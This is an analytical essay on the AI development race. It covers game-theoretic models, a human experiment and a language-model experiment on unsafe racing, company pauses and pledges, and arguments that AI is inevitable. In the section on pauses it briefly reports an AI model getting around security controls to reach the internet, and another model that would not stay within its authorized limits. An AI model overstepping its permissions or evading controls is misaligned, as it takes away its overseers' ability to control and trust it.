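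Requiring more safety research would also achieve less than expected. If every lab had to raise the share of its computing power used for safety research from 5% to 25%, the labs would respond by racing faster, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%. For the same reason, Gan expects the White House Accord, which covers safety controls but not speed, to leave the race as fast as before.

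The takeoff takes 28 months with two labs and 15 with four or five. But if every lab immediately published all its capabilities findings, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the pace of the common rule. Real open-source releases come late and leave much out, so this scenario is better seen as a limiting case than a forecast.

### Using the models to forecast

A game-theoretic forecast depends on its payoffs, and nobody knows the payoffs well enough to say which region applies. People who agree on the logic and the risk of disaster can still forecast either racing or pacing, depending on how much they think a disaster would harm the companies. Gan reports that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10% for a catastrophe. If d in the two-firm game were in that range and a disaster cost the companies only their earnings, they would race. If it did them further harm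 worth 30, ten times what each earns when both pace, they would pace at any d above 6.1%.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post, summarizes the popular argument that we should build dangerous AI because, if we don't, they will. This argument treats the rival's choice as fixed. It is a sound reason to race if the rival will race whatever happens and holding back would do little to reduce the danger. In a coordination game, though, each side may be racing only because it believes the other will race whatever happens. Forecasters who predict a race from incentives therefore have to show that pacing would be unstable even if both sides expected it, or find separate evidence about what the two sides expect.

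A common objection to the models is that AI companies do not simply maximize profits. Their founders and employees may also care about the harm a disaster would do to everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh reply that this concern would make pacing easier to sustain, so a model based only on profits gives a conservative estimate of how much restraint is possible. Concern about harm does make pacing easier, but other motives make it harder. A company may dislike a rival so much that losing to it seems nearly as bad as a disaster, or it may believe that its own AI would be safer than a rival's. If each of two companies believes that its joining the race adds no danger, each will always race if the other does, so two companies with good intentions could be harder to stop than two that cared only about money.

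Another objection is that the payoffs change. Revenue, public fear and one company's lead over another all change within months, and companies can change the payoffs by agreement. Suppose the two companies in the worked game agreed that a lone racer would pay its rival 0.5, so that the racer earned 3.5 and the rival 1.5. Pacing would become stable at d = 29% instead of 50%, and racing would stop being stable at 40% instead of 67%. Tan likewise finds that sharing the prize, or making developers pay for the harm they cause, can eliminate the suicide region. A larger prize has the opposite effect. If a lone racer earned 5 instead of 4, pacing together would become stable only at d = 80%, and between 67% and 80% exactly one company would race.

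The models are probably most useful for examining such changes one at a time, to show which payoffs matter and in which direction. A forecast several years ahead also needs a prediction of how the payoffs will change, which the models don't supply. Even the richer models hold many things constant. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, neither firm can affect the speed at which safety advances, and in Gan's model, each lab chooses one research share for the whole takeoff.

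Models of international competition also treat each state as a single actor. Roussel and colleagues do this, and *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race mainly as a game between the United States and China. But when several American AI executives called for a slower pace in September 2026, the US president disagreed, so it is hard to say what "the United States" preferred. A change of government could suddenly alter a country's payoffs. Internal divisions can also stop a state from keeping its promises, for example if a company or military laboratory continues its work in secret.

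Roussel and colleagues defend using two players because computing power and talent are so concentrated. The simplification is reasonable for decisions that a government makes as one body, such as whether to sign a treaty. It works poorly for predicting how fast a country's companies will develop AI without a treaty, since they compete with one another as well as with foreign rivals. A government could end the race among its own companies by imposing a common rule, but it might refuse for fear of falling behind another country. A forecast of the domestic race therefore depends partly on the international one, but most of these models cover only one of them.

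## How people and AI companies behave in races

Researchers have tested whether people and language models behave as game-theoretic models predict by putting them in a simple race with known payoffs. AI companies' pauses, promises and releases are also evidence, although outsiders don't know what payoffs the companies faced.

### A race between volunteers

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports an online experiment in which pairs of volunteers played companies racing for "technological supremacy". In each round, both players simultaneously chose between safe development, which moved them 1 step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, which gives an average of nine rounds.

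In every round, players also earned 1 point each if both chose safe and 2 each if both chose unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. Whoever had taken more steps at the end won another 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

The cost of unsafe choices came at the end, when the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was

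maximum risk × share of rounds in which the player chose unsafe

The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Tied players each faced this risk, but losers did not.

The next table gives the expected points over nine rounds for players who never change their choice. The last column gives the share of volunteers' choices that were unsafe from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe player against a safe one | Safe player against an unsafe one | Volunteers' unsafe choices |
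|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 | 56% |

At 10%, a player does best by playing unsafe, whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, a player does best by matching the rival, as in a coordination game. Players could also copy each other from round to round, which changes the equilibria. When Fernández Domingos and Han included copying, the only equilibrium strategy at 90% was to start safe and then copy the rival.

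The volunteers responded much less to the risk than these payoffs would suggest. At 90% risk, two players who always chose unsafe could expect about a ninth of what two safe players earned, yet most choices were unsafe. The results didn't support Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered prediction that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%. The volunteers' appetite for risk, measured by a separate gambling task, didn't predict their choices.

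Even the drop from 64% to 56% is uncertain. (One figure caption gives the opposite result, but the summary table and the tests both show a drop.) The researchers added the 10% group after seeing the first results, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. Once they controlled for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant.

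#### Does falling behind make people reckless?

The claim in the paper's title comes from a later search for patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. When both players had just chosen safe, players who were behind were more likely to switch to unsafe. By the paper's estimates, a player with a 50% chance of choosing unsafe when tied would have about a 57% chance when one step behind.

The evidence for this is weak. If position had no effect, a result at least this strong would occur about 5% of the time in the analysis that also accounts for each player's first choice, and 11% of the time in the one that does not. Among players who had just chosen unsafe, the estimated effect is reversed, and those who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose unsafe again. This may be because people who often choose unsafe tend to get ahead.

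There is better evidence that players copied each other. When two players were level and had both been playing safe, a player who would otherwise have had a 50% chance of choosing unsafe had about a 65% chance if the rival chose unsafe. But when the researchers accounted for each pair's general level of unsafe play, the estimated effect fell by more than half and was no longer clearly distinguishable from chance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect differences between aggressive and cautious pairs.

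The experiment's rules also give players who are behind a good reason to choose unsafe development. It earns more in every round, and a player who expects to lose has no setback to fear. In most models of the AI race, a disaster hurts everyone, so a lab that is behind still has something to lose. The experiment therefore can't show whether such a lab would take more risks.

### Language models in the same race

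In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues put seven language models into the same race, with two to five players. They first tested the models' understanding of the game with 41 questions. The models often recalled the rules well but lost track of the state of the race or miscalculated expected payoffs. Giving them the correct arithmetic, or changing the labels they used to answer, sometimes altered their later choices even though the rules stayed the same.

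Models with similar overall shares of unsafe choices responded quite differently to risk, to their rivals' choices and to their own position. Adding players had no consistent effect. In this version of the game, though, adding players also changes the payoffs. If k of N companies choose safe, each company's points for the round are

- safe: 4/D − 1
- unsafe: 1.5 × 4/D

where D = k + 1.5 × (N − k). Two companies that both choose safe earn 1 each, but five that all choose safe lose 0.2 each. If all five choose unsafe, they earn 0.8 each. More competitors therefore make safe development unprofitable from round to round, so a change in behavior wouldn't necessarily be a response to competition itself.

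Neither study is strong evidence of how AI companies will behave. The volunteers played for a few pounds against a stranger they couldn't talk to, and the experiment took about 20 minutes. A company's decision involves executives, staff and investors over months or years, and rivals can negotiate in public or ask for a law. The volunteers could also see exactly what their rival had just done, which AI companies usually can't. But the human experiment gives some reason to doubt forecasts that assume players respond accurately to the danger they face.

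### Pauses and withheld models

AI companies showed restraint in several cases in 2026, which varied in length and in how much the companies gave up. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June, and had probably given up a large part of a lead of several months. This was the longest of the delays and perhaps the one in which a company gave up the most. It fits a company that will accept a real loss to reduce danger, but Mythos already existed, so Anthropic could keep using and improving it during the delay.

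After a security incident involving its AI agents, OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned training run until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in its riskier training and a halt to outside cybersecurity tests. Both companies had urgent problems, and even a company racing at full speed would stop to fix them. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after its largest run resumed.

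During these pauses, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared the situation to a caution flag in motor racing, when drivers slow down behind a safety car and may not overtake. Siegler acknowledged that the AI companies had no formal agreement to slow down. There were only proposals, such as a White House plan to vet the most advanced models before release and a standards body suggested by Demis Hassabis.

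In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of them got around security controls and gained internet access (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). The pause had no fixed end date. OpenAI later said it came at a "real competitive cost" (NDTV Profit, 2026, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*), but outsiders can't easily check how large that cost was. This pause also followed an incident, so it may have been a repair rather than a deliberate choice to develop more slowly.

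The same is true of GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorized to do. Customers wouldn't want such a model either, so withholding it could have been in OpenAI's commercial interest even if the company cared nothing about wider risks.

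#### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic's latest delay is a better test because, according to the company, no incident prompted it. On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. It also fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Smaller research projects continued, which will make up some of the lost time.

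Amodei called six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, it would give up half of its lead. The delay looks smaller relative to the pace of the technology. At METR's latest doubling time of about 110 days, delaying every advance by six weeks would make time horizons 23% shorter on any given date. A company that stopped for six weeks each year would develop at about 88% of full speed. In Gan's model, by contrast, labs that follow the common rule move at about a quarter of racing speed.

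Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check when pretraining begins. Anthropic mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed on October 26, before its shares went on sale. False statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, so Tech Trenches accepts that the company probably moved something. The prospectus is better evidence than the essay, though it still relies on Anthropic's own account of its plans.

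Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day of the announcement, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. The rise doesn't show what investors thought of the delay, because the shares were also joining a major stock index that day, which forced some funds to buy them. UA.News also cites an argument by the Semafor editor Reed Albergotti that slowing down may suit the labs financially. Each new model costs more than the last, so investors can see a path to profit more easily if the companies stop spending billions on an endless race.

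### Promises to slow down

Promising to slow down is easier than actually pausing, especially if the promise depends on what others do. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped an earlier promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change is a clear sign of competitive pressure, because the earlier promise applied whatever rivals did and the company decided it could no longer keep such a promise.

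By June, Anthropic had made another pledge, to slow down only if every rival did too. Tech Trenches objected that at least one rival would always refuse, so Anthropic would never have to act on it. Fudan University summarizes the reasoning behind a similar proposal, which is that a lab that stops alone falls behind without making the world much safer, so labs in several countries would have to stop together and have some way to check that the others had. Such a pledge is sensible in a coordination game, but it would also suit a company that never intended to stop.

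Anthropic's behavior doesn't closely match these promises. It was holding back Mythos in the same month it weakened its policy, and in November it delayed training without waiting for its rivals. Perhaps it felt able to do this because it was doing well. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a leader can pause while others try to catch up, and Anthropic's policy makes a similar exception for a company with a significant lead.

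#### The call to pace the frontier

In the summer of 2026, the "Pacing the Frontier" letter called for preparations in case AI development needed to slow down. It started a debate about when slowing down would be wise. Zvi writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI's security incident then left many people far more worried. Preparing to slow down requires little sacrifice, so support for the letter is weak evidence that anyone would slow down.

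In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies should slow down now so that safety work can keep up. He wanted outside evaluators in AI companies, joint action by democratic governments and industry to govern the pace, and coordination with China. Altman agreed almost immediately, and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, also expressed support. OpenAI promised to admit evaluators, as Anthropic had.

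Both companies have since let evaluators in. But Zvi says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither has given them the full employee-like access it promised, partly to protect its intellectual property. Such access matters for any agreement to slow down, because rivals will trust the agreement only if someone can check that they are all keeping to it.

ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, pointing out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. If companies already delay risky models when they need to, a common rule would add little. This argument is stronger for dangers that a company can find in its own tests before release than for dangers that arise because every company is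 moving too fast.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also disagreed with Amodei. Slower development would probably reduce orders for Nvidia's chips. President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). His position makes pacing harder because companies may need the government's help. Rivals that agree among themselves to slow down could be breaking competition law, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal.

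Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, ten days before its shares began trading. Anthropic had probably trained these models before the call to slow down, so the releases don't prove that Amodei was insincere. A pause in training can take months to affect what customers see.

#### New proposals in November

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejected a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable. He did promise that for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research meant to improve future models, although it may use it for safety work. He also wants the law to make all frontier companies wait 60 to 90 days when a new model is much more capable. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he presents Anthropic's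 measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

The 14-day wait probably won't slow Anthropic much. Its September and November releases were 48 days apart, so if it finished training frontier models at about that rate, the wait would take up less than a third of the time between them. A wait of 60 to 90 days would last longer than that interval. The company also decides for itself which research counts as safety work.

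Amodei thinks competition can encourage caution as well as haste. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in those practices. He calls this a "Race to the Top". OpenAI, for example, copied a safety practice when it promised to admit evaluators, although both companies were under intense public pressure at the time. Zvi objects that Anthropic also races to build more powerful AI, which pushes its rivals to do the same, and that the safety practices they copy are still far from adequate.

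Later the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The limits could rise as safety methods improve, but companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each new threshold. According to Mint's *'People must remain in control of future'*, OpenAI wants common standards so that cautious companies don't lose out to rivals.

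OpenAI also promised to publish its models' scores on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which would give rivals some information about the company's progress. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that labs calculate perplexity differently, so their scores are hard to compare. The proposal also leaves out what role governments would play and what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

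Some critics see self-interest in these appeals for regulation. In 2025 David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of stirring up fear to obtain rules that would protect it from competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that companies usually capture regulation slowly and behind closed doors, whereas the public is watching the AI debate closely and is mostly wary of the industry. Both could be partly right, since a company might want to reduce danger and also prefer rules that it can afford to follow more easily than its rivals can.

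### Agreements in Washington and with China

On September 29, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee for each company. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes it as voluntary. Its signatories include Meta and Nvidia, whose leaders had resisted calls for a slowdown. They could sign without changing their minds because the accord doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI. It is better evidence that the companies will cooperate when doing so requires little of them than that they will stop racing.

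The United States and China agreed that month to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to keep talking. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the next exchange was due by November. An incident channel could keep one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, and regular talks could build some of the trust that pacing requires. But neither government has agreed to slow down, and Amodei himself wants to keep restricting chip exports to China while the two countries talk. The agreement could therefore be an early step towards a joint slowdown or an attempt to make the race less dangerous.

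### Why the record cannot identify the game

Whether a company will keep pacing depends on which game it is playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, it races no matter what it expects its rival to do. In a coordination game, it does what it expects its rival to do. If the danger is high enough, it paces even if it expects its rival to race.

A company's pause is consistent with both the coordination game and the case where danger is high enough that pacing is the better choice whatever its rival does. To tell them apart, outsiders would need to know what the company expected its rival to do, and the companies themselves seem unsure what to expect. OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow similar standards. Between September and November, OpenAI and Anthropic each publicly called for a slower pace, so each could have expected the other to hold back.

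Short pauses don't rule out a prisoner's dilemma either. A company that intends to race may still stop to fix a security problem, avoid a lawsuit or improve its reputation before selling shares. All of these motives could have affected some decisions in 2026. The payoffs were probably changing too, so a company could have been in a prisoner's dilemma in February and a coordination game by November.

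The record is also small and selective. Most cases come from two companies, and several followed the same summer of security problems, so they aren't independent. Companies have good reasons to announce a pause but little reason to announce that they rushed a safety test to keep up with a rival. Outsiders can't tell how many such decisions went unannounced, or how fast the companies would have moved without the pauses.

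Anthropic's January decision could be more informative. Amodei has said the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety. If Anthropic kept waiting while a rival trained a clearly stronger model, that would be evidence that it thinks the danger justifies slowing down alone. If it resumed as soon as a rival moved ahead, that would be evidence for one of the other two games. To tell which one, outsiders would also need to see whether Anthropic keeps to a slower pace when it can verify that its rivals are too.

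## Arguments that the course of AI is predetermined

If someone will build the same AI systems anyway, a company that pauses changes only who builds them first. People in the AI industry often talk this way. "Technology happens because it is possible," Sam Altman told the New York Times in 2019. Obsolete, the journalist Garrison Lovely's newsletter, quotes the remark in an essay arguing that no technology is inevitable. It also describes effective accelerationism, a movement whose followers say human-level AI will arrive because of the second law of thermodynamics. That law says that disorder in an isolated system doesn't decrease, and it has no bearing on whether people build AI.

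Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, make a more serious argument. They founded Mechanize, a startup that wants to automate every job. Their case has four premises:

1. People discover technologies in roughly the order that physical constraints allow, because each one depends on earlier ones.
2. Once a useful technology becomes possible, economic incentives ensure that someone develops it.
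3. Bans and regulations can delay a technology that offers quick, overwhelming advantages, but they can't prevent it.
4. AI that replaces workers offers such advantages, and tools that only assist workers can't match it.

"The Future of AI Is Already Written" concludes that full automation will come regardless of what people choose. It compares humanity to a stream running into a valley. Barriers can slow the water, but it still reaches the valley floor.

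The argument can hold even if each company and government has a choice, as long as there are enough of them. Suppose 20 could take the next step, and each has a 98% chance of holding back in any given year. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them hold back for ten years is 0.98^200, or under 2%. If all 20 instead follow a treaty that has a 98% chance of surviving each year, the chance that they all hold back for ten years is at least 0.98^10, or about 82%. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether the decisions are independent. AI companies watch one another and buy chips from the same few suppliers, so their decisions aren't fully independent, but no treaty binds them either.

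### Do technologies arrive in a fixed order?

Simultaneous invention is the main evidence that technologies arrive in a fixed order. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to extract aluminum. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain first ran their jet engines within weeks of each other in 1937. On February 14, 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent papers for nearly identical telephones. The sociologist Robert Merton thought that inventions made only once were the exceptions that needed explaining.

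These cases are good evidence that no single inventor matters much, but weaker evidence about the choices of whole societies, because both inventors in each pair had learned much the same science and lived in industrial countries where people wanted the product. A list of simultaneous inventions also leaves out everything that people could have invented but didn't.

Societies that developed separately are a better test of whether technology follows a set course. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Spanish and the Aztecs had been apart for over 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, street grids, currency and bureaucracies. Barnett and colleagues conclude that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem. But writing appeared in Mesopotamia before 3000 BC and in Mesoamerica roughly two thousand years later. People in the Near East were smelting iron more than 2,500 years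 before Cortés landed, and the Aztecs never did. The comparison gives some support to the idea that separate societies converge on the same technologies, but it also suggests that they can develop them millennia apart.

In *Technocalvinism*, Drago points to technologies that societies knew about and didn't use. Mesoamericans put wheels on toys but not on carts, even though the Maya built paved roads, one of them over 60 miles long. The usual explanation is that they had no animals to pull carts. Drago replies that people could have pushed wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but used them to carry goods on their backs instead of pulling carts. Llamas and porters may have been better on steep mountain paths, in which case the example fits the idea that people adopt technologies that benefit them. His other examples are harder to explain this way. The Greeks, for example, built a geared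 device for tracking the heavens in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex for about 1,500 years.

Drago also objects that the theory is unfalsifiable, since its supporters can say that any technology nobody developed must not have offered a decisive advantage. To make it testable, they would have to specify in advance how large an advantage counts as decisive and how soon they expect someone to build a technology that offers it. Barnett and colleagues come closest to this with GPT-4. They estimate from Nvidia's revenue that enough compute to train such a model first existed around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

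That is a short delay, but the starting date depended on choices too. Nvidia had grown by selling chips to video game players. Google published the design behind modern language models when it could have kept the design secret, and OpenAI began as a nonprofit with money from donors who expected no return. Different decisions might have moved GPT-4's release by years, although they probably wouldn't have prevented something like it forever.

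Even if some technologies strictly depend on others, the order in which people develop them remains largely open. If ten inventions all require electricity but don't require one another, people could make them in 3,628,800 different orders. Drago argues that societies can use this freedom to develop protective technologies first, such as by building defenses against cyberattacks before finding better ways to carry them out. Researchers call this differential technological development.

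### Why competition makes refusal difficult

Even if technologies don't come in a fixed order, competition may leave people little room to refuse one. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the political scientist Allan Dafoe recalled an old argument against determinism, that technology only opens a door and doesn't force anyone to do anything. He replied that "it's military economic competition that forces us through". A group can ignore a new technology until another group gains an advantage from it. The first group then has to adopt the technology too, or lose resources to the second.

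This mechanism works only if the advantage is large and comes at the expense of groups that refuse. The groups must also be in contact, nobody can be strong enough to stop the first adopter, and the process must last long enough that refusing harms those who do it. Dafoe accepts that determinism can be right on a large scale, across many societies and long periods, while explanations based on human choice are right on a smaller one.

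Japan is an example of technological restraint that lasted until foreign competition became almost impossible to resist. From the 1630s its rulers cut off most foreign contact and tightly controlled the making of guns. With no outside rival pressing them, they kept this up for more than two hundred years. American warships arrived in 1853, and within 15 years a new government had taken power and was importing Western industry and weapons.

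The pressure also varies between periods. *Technological Change and the International System* argues that leaders do more to speed up the adoption of new technology when states compete harder, because they fear becoming vulnerable. If that is right, Dafoe's mechanism supports the conditional forecast that AI will be hard to resist if competition stays intense. An agreement that rivals could verify might reduce the pressure. In a coordination game, competitors can also settle at either a slow pace or a fast one.

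Barnett and colleagues give several examples of controls that failed. Catholic rulers licensed and censored printing but couldn't stop Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early 19th century, and smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, but its controls collapsed within five years as the software spread online.

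In each case, the thing that leaked was information, which is easy to copy. A finished AI model is also easy to copy, but training a frontier model takes scarce chips and buildings large enough to be visible in satellite images. Printing also spread more slowly than the example suggests. The first Ottoman press to print Turkish books for Muslim readers opened in the 1720s, nearly three centuries after Gutenberg's, although historians disagree about how much of the delay a ban caused.

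Falling costs are a better argument for determinism. At recent rates of progress in chips and algorithms, the cost of training a model of a given ability falls about 4.5-fold a year. A training run that costs $1 billion now would cost about $560,000 in five years, which thousands of organizations could afford. A limit on large training runs might therefore work for a few years and then fail. But a strict limit would also slow some of the research that makes training cheaper.

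### Cloning, nuclear power and nuclear weapons

The next table compares three cases in which people held back from a technology.

| Case | Incentive to proceed | Cost of enforcement | How long restraint held | Determinist's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning people | Weak, because a clone takes 20 years to grow up | Low: laws, and the threat of prison or a ruined career | 30 years so far | The benefits come too slowly for this to be a fair test |
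| New nuclear power plants in the United States | Moderate: steady electricity with little pollution | Low: plants need permits and are impossible to hide | 34 years without a new construction permit | Other fuels worked about as well |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | Very strong: protection against invasion | High: inspections, sanctions, alliances and sometimes force | More than 50 years, with some failures | The great powers already had them |

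Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, was born in 1996. In 2018 Chinese researchers announced that they had cloned monkeys by a similar method, implanting 79 embryos in 21 surrogate mothers to get two healthy infants. Nobody has shown that they have cloned a person. Laws and professional disgust are part of the reason, but a procedure with so many failures would put off most doctors anyway. A small team can still break such a taboo, as He Jiankui did in 2018 when he announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited. A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

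Barnett and colleagues accept that cloning looks like a counterexample. They reply that cloning would take many decades to give anyone a competitive advantage, and that a single generation is too short a test. This is a fair point about whether restraint can last forever, but thirty years is a very long time for a forecast about AI. Restraint of that length would delay AI that can complete month-long software projects until the 2050s.

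American regulators issued no permits to build new reactors between 1978 and 2012. Utilities canceled over 100 orders, some before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, because costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected. France, using similar technology, got about three quarters of its electricity from reactors by 1990. Barnett and colleagues say nuclear energy was easy to constrain because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectric power were nearly as good. That seems right, although regulation was also one reason nuclear power became so expensive.

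Drago uses energy to make the opposite point. Fossil fuels once had no good substitute either, but governments helped create one by subsidizing renewable power for years before it could compete. A society that dislikes a technology can therefore develop alternatives to it as well as ban it. A determinist could reply that nuclear power is coming back. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy electricity from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which its owner planned to restart.

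Barnett and colleagues say the true test of human control is technologies with unique, irreplaceable capabilities, and they use nuclear weapons as their example. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Nine countries have them today, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970. Japan and Germany could build them but rely on American protection instead. South Africa built six and dismantled them. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000.

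Maintaining this restraint has required inspections, sanctions and military force, such as Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981. India and Pakistan never accepted it, and North Korea abandoned it. The great powers also built the bomb and kept it, which supports the determinist claim that someone will develop a decisive technology. But Barnett and colleagues also say that any nation without advanced AI will quickly fall far behind, so every nation must adopt it. Yet most countries have lived without nuclear weapons for eighty years, often because an ally's weapons were a good enough substitute. A promise to share the benefits of AI might similarly persuade some countries not to develop their own.

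Advanced AI promises a military advantage, as nuclear weapons did, and like nuclear power it currently depends on large, visible facilities. Unlike human cloning, it also earns money at every stage of development, because customers pay for each improved model. Developers therefore lose income as soon as they hold back.

### Would replacing workers beat assisting them?

The premise that full automation will outcompete assistance is based on an example about cleaning. A better vacuum cleaner still needs a person in the room, whereas a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. More generally, if people must still do a fraction f of the work, each person's output can rise at most 1/f-fold, however fast the machines are. The limit is tenfold if people do 10% of the work, and full automation removes it.

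But replacing people is profitable only if machines can do the last 10% more cheaply, which doesn't follow from the claim that machines can in principle do any task. Some customers will also prefer a human, for example to look after their children, and the law may require a person to take responsibility for a decision.

Drago thinks AI that assists people could remain competitive, because workers threatened with replacement would pay for tools that keep them employed, and having so many customers would help developers improve those tools quickly. He suggests personal AI trained on what each user knows, cheaper models that small groups can run themselves, and very capable systems confined to narrow fields. A weakness of the market argument is that people who lose their jobs have less to spend on such tools. Drago partly recognizes this when he says developers need to act now, while ordinary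 people are still powerful consumers. He admits that both his vision and Mechanize's are speculative.

### What inevitability leaves open

Suppose that full automation is certain to come eventually. Let a be the yearly rate at which it arrives, if it hasn't arrived already. The chance that it arrives within T years is then

1 − e^(−aT)

| Yearly rate | Within 3 years | Within 30 years | Eventually |
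|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 59% | 99.99% | 100% |
| 3% | 9% | 59% | 100% |
| 0.3% | 1% | 9% | 100% |

All three rows are consistent with inevitability, but someone forecasting what AI will do by 2028 needs to know which row is closest to the truth. The argument from Mechanize doesn't help with that, because it allows for a delay of any length before AI reaches the predetermined outcome. A treaty that stopped AI development for fifty years would be consistent with the thesis, but it would make nearly every current forecast wrong, because a forecast with a date is largely a claim about how long the delay will be.

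Barnett himself has treated the timing as uncertain. In an earlier article that Drago quotes, he gave about a one-in-three chance that human wages would fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within 100. He was forecasting an effect of AI rather than full automation itself, but predicting when either will happen requires evidence beyond the claim that the technology will come.

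The certainty in the last column also depends on the yearly rate not falling too quickly. Suppose it starts at 30% but halves every two years because governments get better at cooperating. The rate then adds up to 0.3 × 2/0.693, or about 0.87, over all future time, and the chance that full automation never arrives is e^(−0.87), or 42%. Failed bans from past centuries show how well people coordinated then. Anyone arguing for inevitability needs a reason to think that people won't become much better at coordinating. Falling costs are one such reason, since they increase the number of parties that would have to coordinate.

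*Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by a self-described technodeterminist, argues that the route to an inevitable outcome matters as well as the date. It gives the example of countries that left British rule. The writer thinks their independence was bound to come, but the United States won its freedom quickly, Canada and Australia gained power gradually, and India's independence displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. The essay also challenges the stream metaphor by pointing out that some of the world's water is in lakes and glaciers, and that some ice has stayed frozen for over a million years.

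Barnett and colleagues don't deny that people can affect the timing of full automation. They argue that society should speed it up, because new medical cures and material abundance would far outweigh the downsides. Even if automation is inevitable, whether society should speed it up depends on how dangerous the transition is and whether more time would make it safer.

### The idle argument

People who believe that an outcome is inevitable may conclude that there is no point in trying to change anything. Ancient philosophers called this reasoning the idle argument. Cicero reports the version about the patient and the doctor in *On Fate*, in roughly this form:

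1. If you are fated to recover from this illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If you are fated not to recover, you won't recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. One or the other is fated.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

The mistake is to say that if you are fated to recover, you will recover whether or not you call the doctor. As Chrysippus replied, you may be fated to recover by calling the doctor. He also gave the example of the wrestler Milo. If Milo is fated to wrestle at Olympia, he must also be fated to have an opponent, and it would be absurd to say that he will wrestle whether or not anyone faces him.

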